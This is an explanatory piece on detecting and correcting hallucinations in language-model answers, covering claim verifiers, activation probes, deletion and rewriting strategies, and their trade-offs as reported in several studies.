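A verifier can catch a repeated error because it compares the claim with a document. It receives a claim and some passages, and returns either a verdict on whether the passages support the claim or a probability that they do. Researchers use judge models in the same way to score finished answers, but a product has to run the check while the user waits, which favours small models.

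*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a verifier built around a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The verifier plans a web search, summarises the pages it finds, searches again if necessary and then gives a verdict. It reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a test of real-world claims, and outperformed earlier systems that used much larger models. *ThinknCheck* (2026) instead trains compact verifiers to write out their reasoning before they decide.

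In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited every claim that a verifier model flagged. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines without retrieving any text, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 checked answers.

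Only 284 of the 606 flags, or 47%, marked a claim that contradicted the guidelines. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guidelines and the verifier was wrong. The other 87 claims followed a different source or another version of the guidelines. Restricting the search to the relevant section of the right guideline raised the share of correct flags to 51%, from 45% when the search covered longer passages from all four guidelines.

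The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so its false alarms amounted to only about 2% of the sound ones. But real errors were so rare that even this low rate produced almost as many false alarms as correct flags.

The verifier also missed errors. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five that were wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. Although that range is wide, the verifier may well have missed more errors than it caught. All five wrong claims were close to correct. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another overstated the strength of a recommendation.

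### Reading the model's activations

A probe can raise a warning while the model is still writing. Activation steering uses probes to decide where to change a model's activations, but a detector only has to read them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations:

1. Several open models wrote long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labelled each name, date and citation as supported or unsupported.
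2. For each token, the researchers recorded the activations h from a layer near the end of the model.
3. They trained a probe to turn these activations into the probability that the token belongs to an unsupported detail.
4. The probe now scores each token as the model writes it, and a name or date takes the highest score among its tokens.

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. Taking the highest score helps because an error may lie in a single token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002".

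On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version trained together with small additions to the model's parameters reached 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, this version caught 72% of the unsupported ones. It did almost as well on medical questions of a kind it hadn't seen in training.

The accuracy of the labels limits how much can be concluded from these scores. The labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

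The probes' main weakness is that they can miss false connections between real things. "Brunel designed the Forth Bridge" names a real engineer and a real bridge, so there is no invented name to detect. The probes also don't specifically check for contradictions with a document the user supplied. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues considered them too unreliable to use in products. In a test on short questions, the system stopped and abstained whenever a token's score was too high, but achieving a meaningful reduction in errors this way also lost about half of the correct answers.

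A probe normally requires access to the writing model's activations, which most commercial providers don't offer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by feeding the finished answer to a separate open model and reading that model's activations. Each probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and the method has not been tested on long documents. Obeso and colleagues also found that AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when a probe was applied to another model's answers.

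A detector can read a model's activations and still perform poorly. On retrieval-based answers in *OpenHalDet*, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84, but one of the weaker activation-based methods never exceeded 0.58.

### A draft with 100 claims

Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones, and the system deletes everything it flags.

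| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Flagged and deleted | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Left in the answer | 2 | 81 | 83 |

Deleting the 17 flagged claims lowers the share of unsupported claims from 10% to 2.4%, but it also removes nine supported claims. Only 8 of the 17 flags (47%) are correct, the same share as in the cardiology audit. If an unsupported claim did as much harm as a supported one did good, deleting the flagged claims would make the answer slightly worse. Deletion makes sense when errors do more harm than that, as with drug doses.

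### Deleting, marking, searching again or rewriting

Instead of deleting the 17 flagged claims, the system could mark them as doubtful. The reader would keep all 90 supported claims, but nine of them would be wrongly marked. Two unsupported claims would have no warning, which might make them look more reliable.

A second search is useful when the first one missed the evidence. If the first search found a page that gives a bridge's location but not its opening date, the system can search for the date and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. If it still finds nothing, it can keep the location and state that it couldn't confirm the date.

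In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared deleting unsupported claims with two ways of repairing them. They split 916 answers that a detector had flagged into 7,926 claims, and a verifier marked 3,014 of these for repair. The system deleted the marked claims, replaced them with text from the source, or had a model rewrite them. A second check rejected any replacement or rewrite that introduced new names or numbers or still lacked support. If every attempt failed, the system deleted the claim.

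The table gives the verdicts of one of three judge models, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Treatment of flagged claims | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content and rewriting kept the most claims. All three judges ranked the treatments in this order, although their estimates of the improvement differed greatly. The Llama judge flagged unsupported content in 78% of the answers that human annotators considered clean, so the percentages in the last column are probably too high.

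Deleting a partly supported claim can remove supported information. In one example, the draft stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

Replacement can also lose the supported part of a claim. A restaurant description called the ambience "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The system replaced the whole claim with a source sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", which was supported but about a different subject. Rewriting the claim instead kept the first half of the description and removed the rest. Counting the claims kept can't distinguish these results. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't test which version readers preferred.

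The system made many unnecessary repairs. Among the claims the researchers could match to human annotations, the verifier caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of its flags were correct. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had considered clean.

### From Chain-of-Verification to newer editors

Chain-of-Verification, a system from 2023, established one of the usual ways of rewriting a draft. A model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them separately so that the draft's wording doesn't influence the answers, and then revises the draft. But Huang points out that the model relies on the same knowledge for both the draft and the check, so a misconception can survive.

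RARR checks a draft against outside evidence. It writes questions about the draft, searches for answers and makes small edits where the evidence disagrees with the draft. Huang reports a comparison with another editor, EFEC, that used the same evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the share of text with support by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR raised the share by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90% of cases.

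Evidence can still mislead an editor if it is about the wrong subject. Suppose a draft states that the Forth Bridge "carries trains and opened in 1894", and the search returns only a page about the Forth Road Bridge. The editor might change the sentence to "carries cars and opened in 1964". The date would still be wrong, and the draft was right that the bridge carries trains. A second check against the same page would approve the new sentence. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) identifies this dependence on a single retrieval method as a common weakness of correction systems.

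Newer systems try to limit what the editor can change. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses a separate critic model to find faults, and the critic's feedback guides the model that edits the answer. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), which covers answers about images as well as text, gives the editor a list of flagged claims. The editor may correct, keep or remove those claims, but it may not add new facts or change other claims except to keep the text coherent.

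Even an editor that follows such rules can introduce errors if the verifier flags correct claims. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rewrote flagged claims up to three times. It fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors that the verifier had found. But the verifier had also flagged 75 distinct claims that were correct, and rewriting made 15 of these wrong and 17 vaguer.

After correction, the verifier still rejected 76 claims, and 49 of them were genuine errors. The correction step had introduced 17 of those 49 (35%). Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure counts only errors that the verifier still flagged. The doctor's review suggests that the verifier missed about 450 others, in which case up to about a quarter of the answers could contain a genuine error.

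### Delay, cost and shared errors

Probes add the least delay because they use activations the model has already computed. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) found that a probe's running time was small compared with the 4.3 seconds the model took to write an answer. Sampling is much slower. SelfCheckGPT writes 20 extra answers. To check a draft with 100 claims, semantic entropy would need to write at least 300 short answers and then group them.

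Checking an answer against documents can be cheap but slow. With the cardiology system, writing, checking and correcting an answer of six or seven sentences cost less than two cents. Users wait longer because the system must finish the draft, retrieve evidence and sometimes rewrite. A chat assistant that normally displays text as it writes would have to hold the text back or change sentences the user had already read. *FastDC* (2026) shortens the rewriting step by reusing unchanged text. If an editor changes a museum's opening year from 1997 to 1998, the system can copy the words around the date in groups instead of generating each token separately.

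Running a check several times catches more errors. In the cardiology study, a single run found 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. But false alarms also add up across runs, and repetition can't correct a mistake the verifier makes every time.

A second checker helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose two independent checkers, each as accurate as the one in the earlier example, examine the draft with 100 claims.

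| Rule for deletion | Unsupported claims left | Supported claims deleted | Unsupported share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker flags the claim | 2 | 9 | 2.4% |
| Either of two checkers flags it | 0.4 | 17.1 | 0.5% |
| Both checkers flag it | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.9% |

If the two checkers make exactly the same mistakes, all three rows are identical and the second check adds nothing. Similarly, a checker that relies on the same false information as the writer will approve the writer's false claim.

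Different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore added activations from a second model to their probes. When they trained and tested the probes on the same kind of question, the AUROC for repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

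Disagreement between checkers can also help people choose which claims to review. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 300 claims that the smaller verifier had accepted. The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed but in only 2 of 89 others. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so a model from another developer might have caught more errors.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a product runs such checks. The audits of Google's AI Overviews measured finished text, and a low error rate in that text could come from the writing model, the search system or a checker. To show that a checker improves its answers, a company would also need to publish how many supported claims the checker deletes or damages, because an audit of the final text can't measure that.
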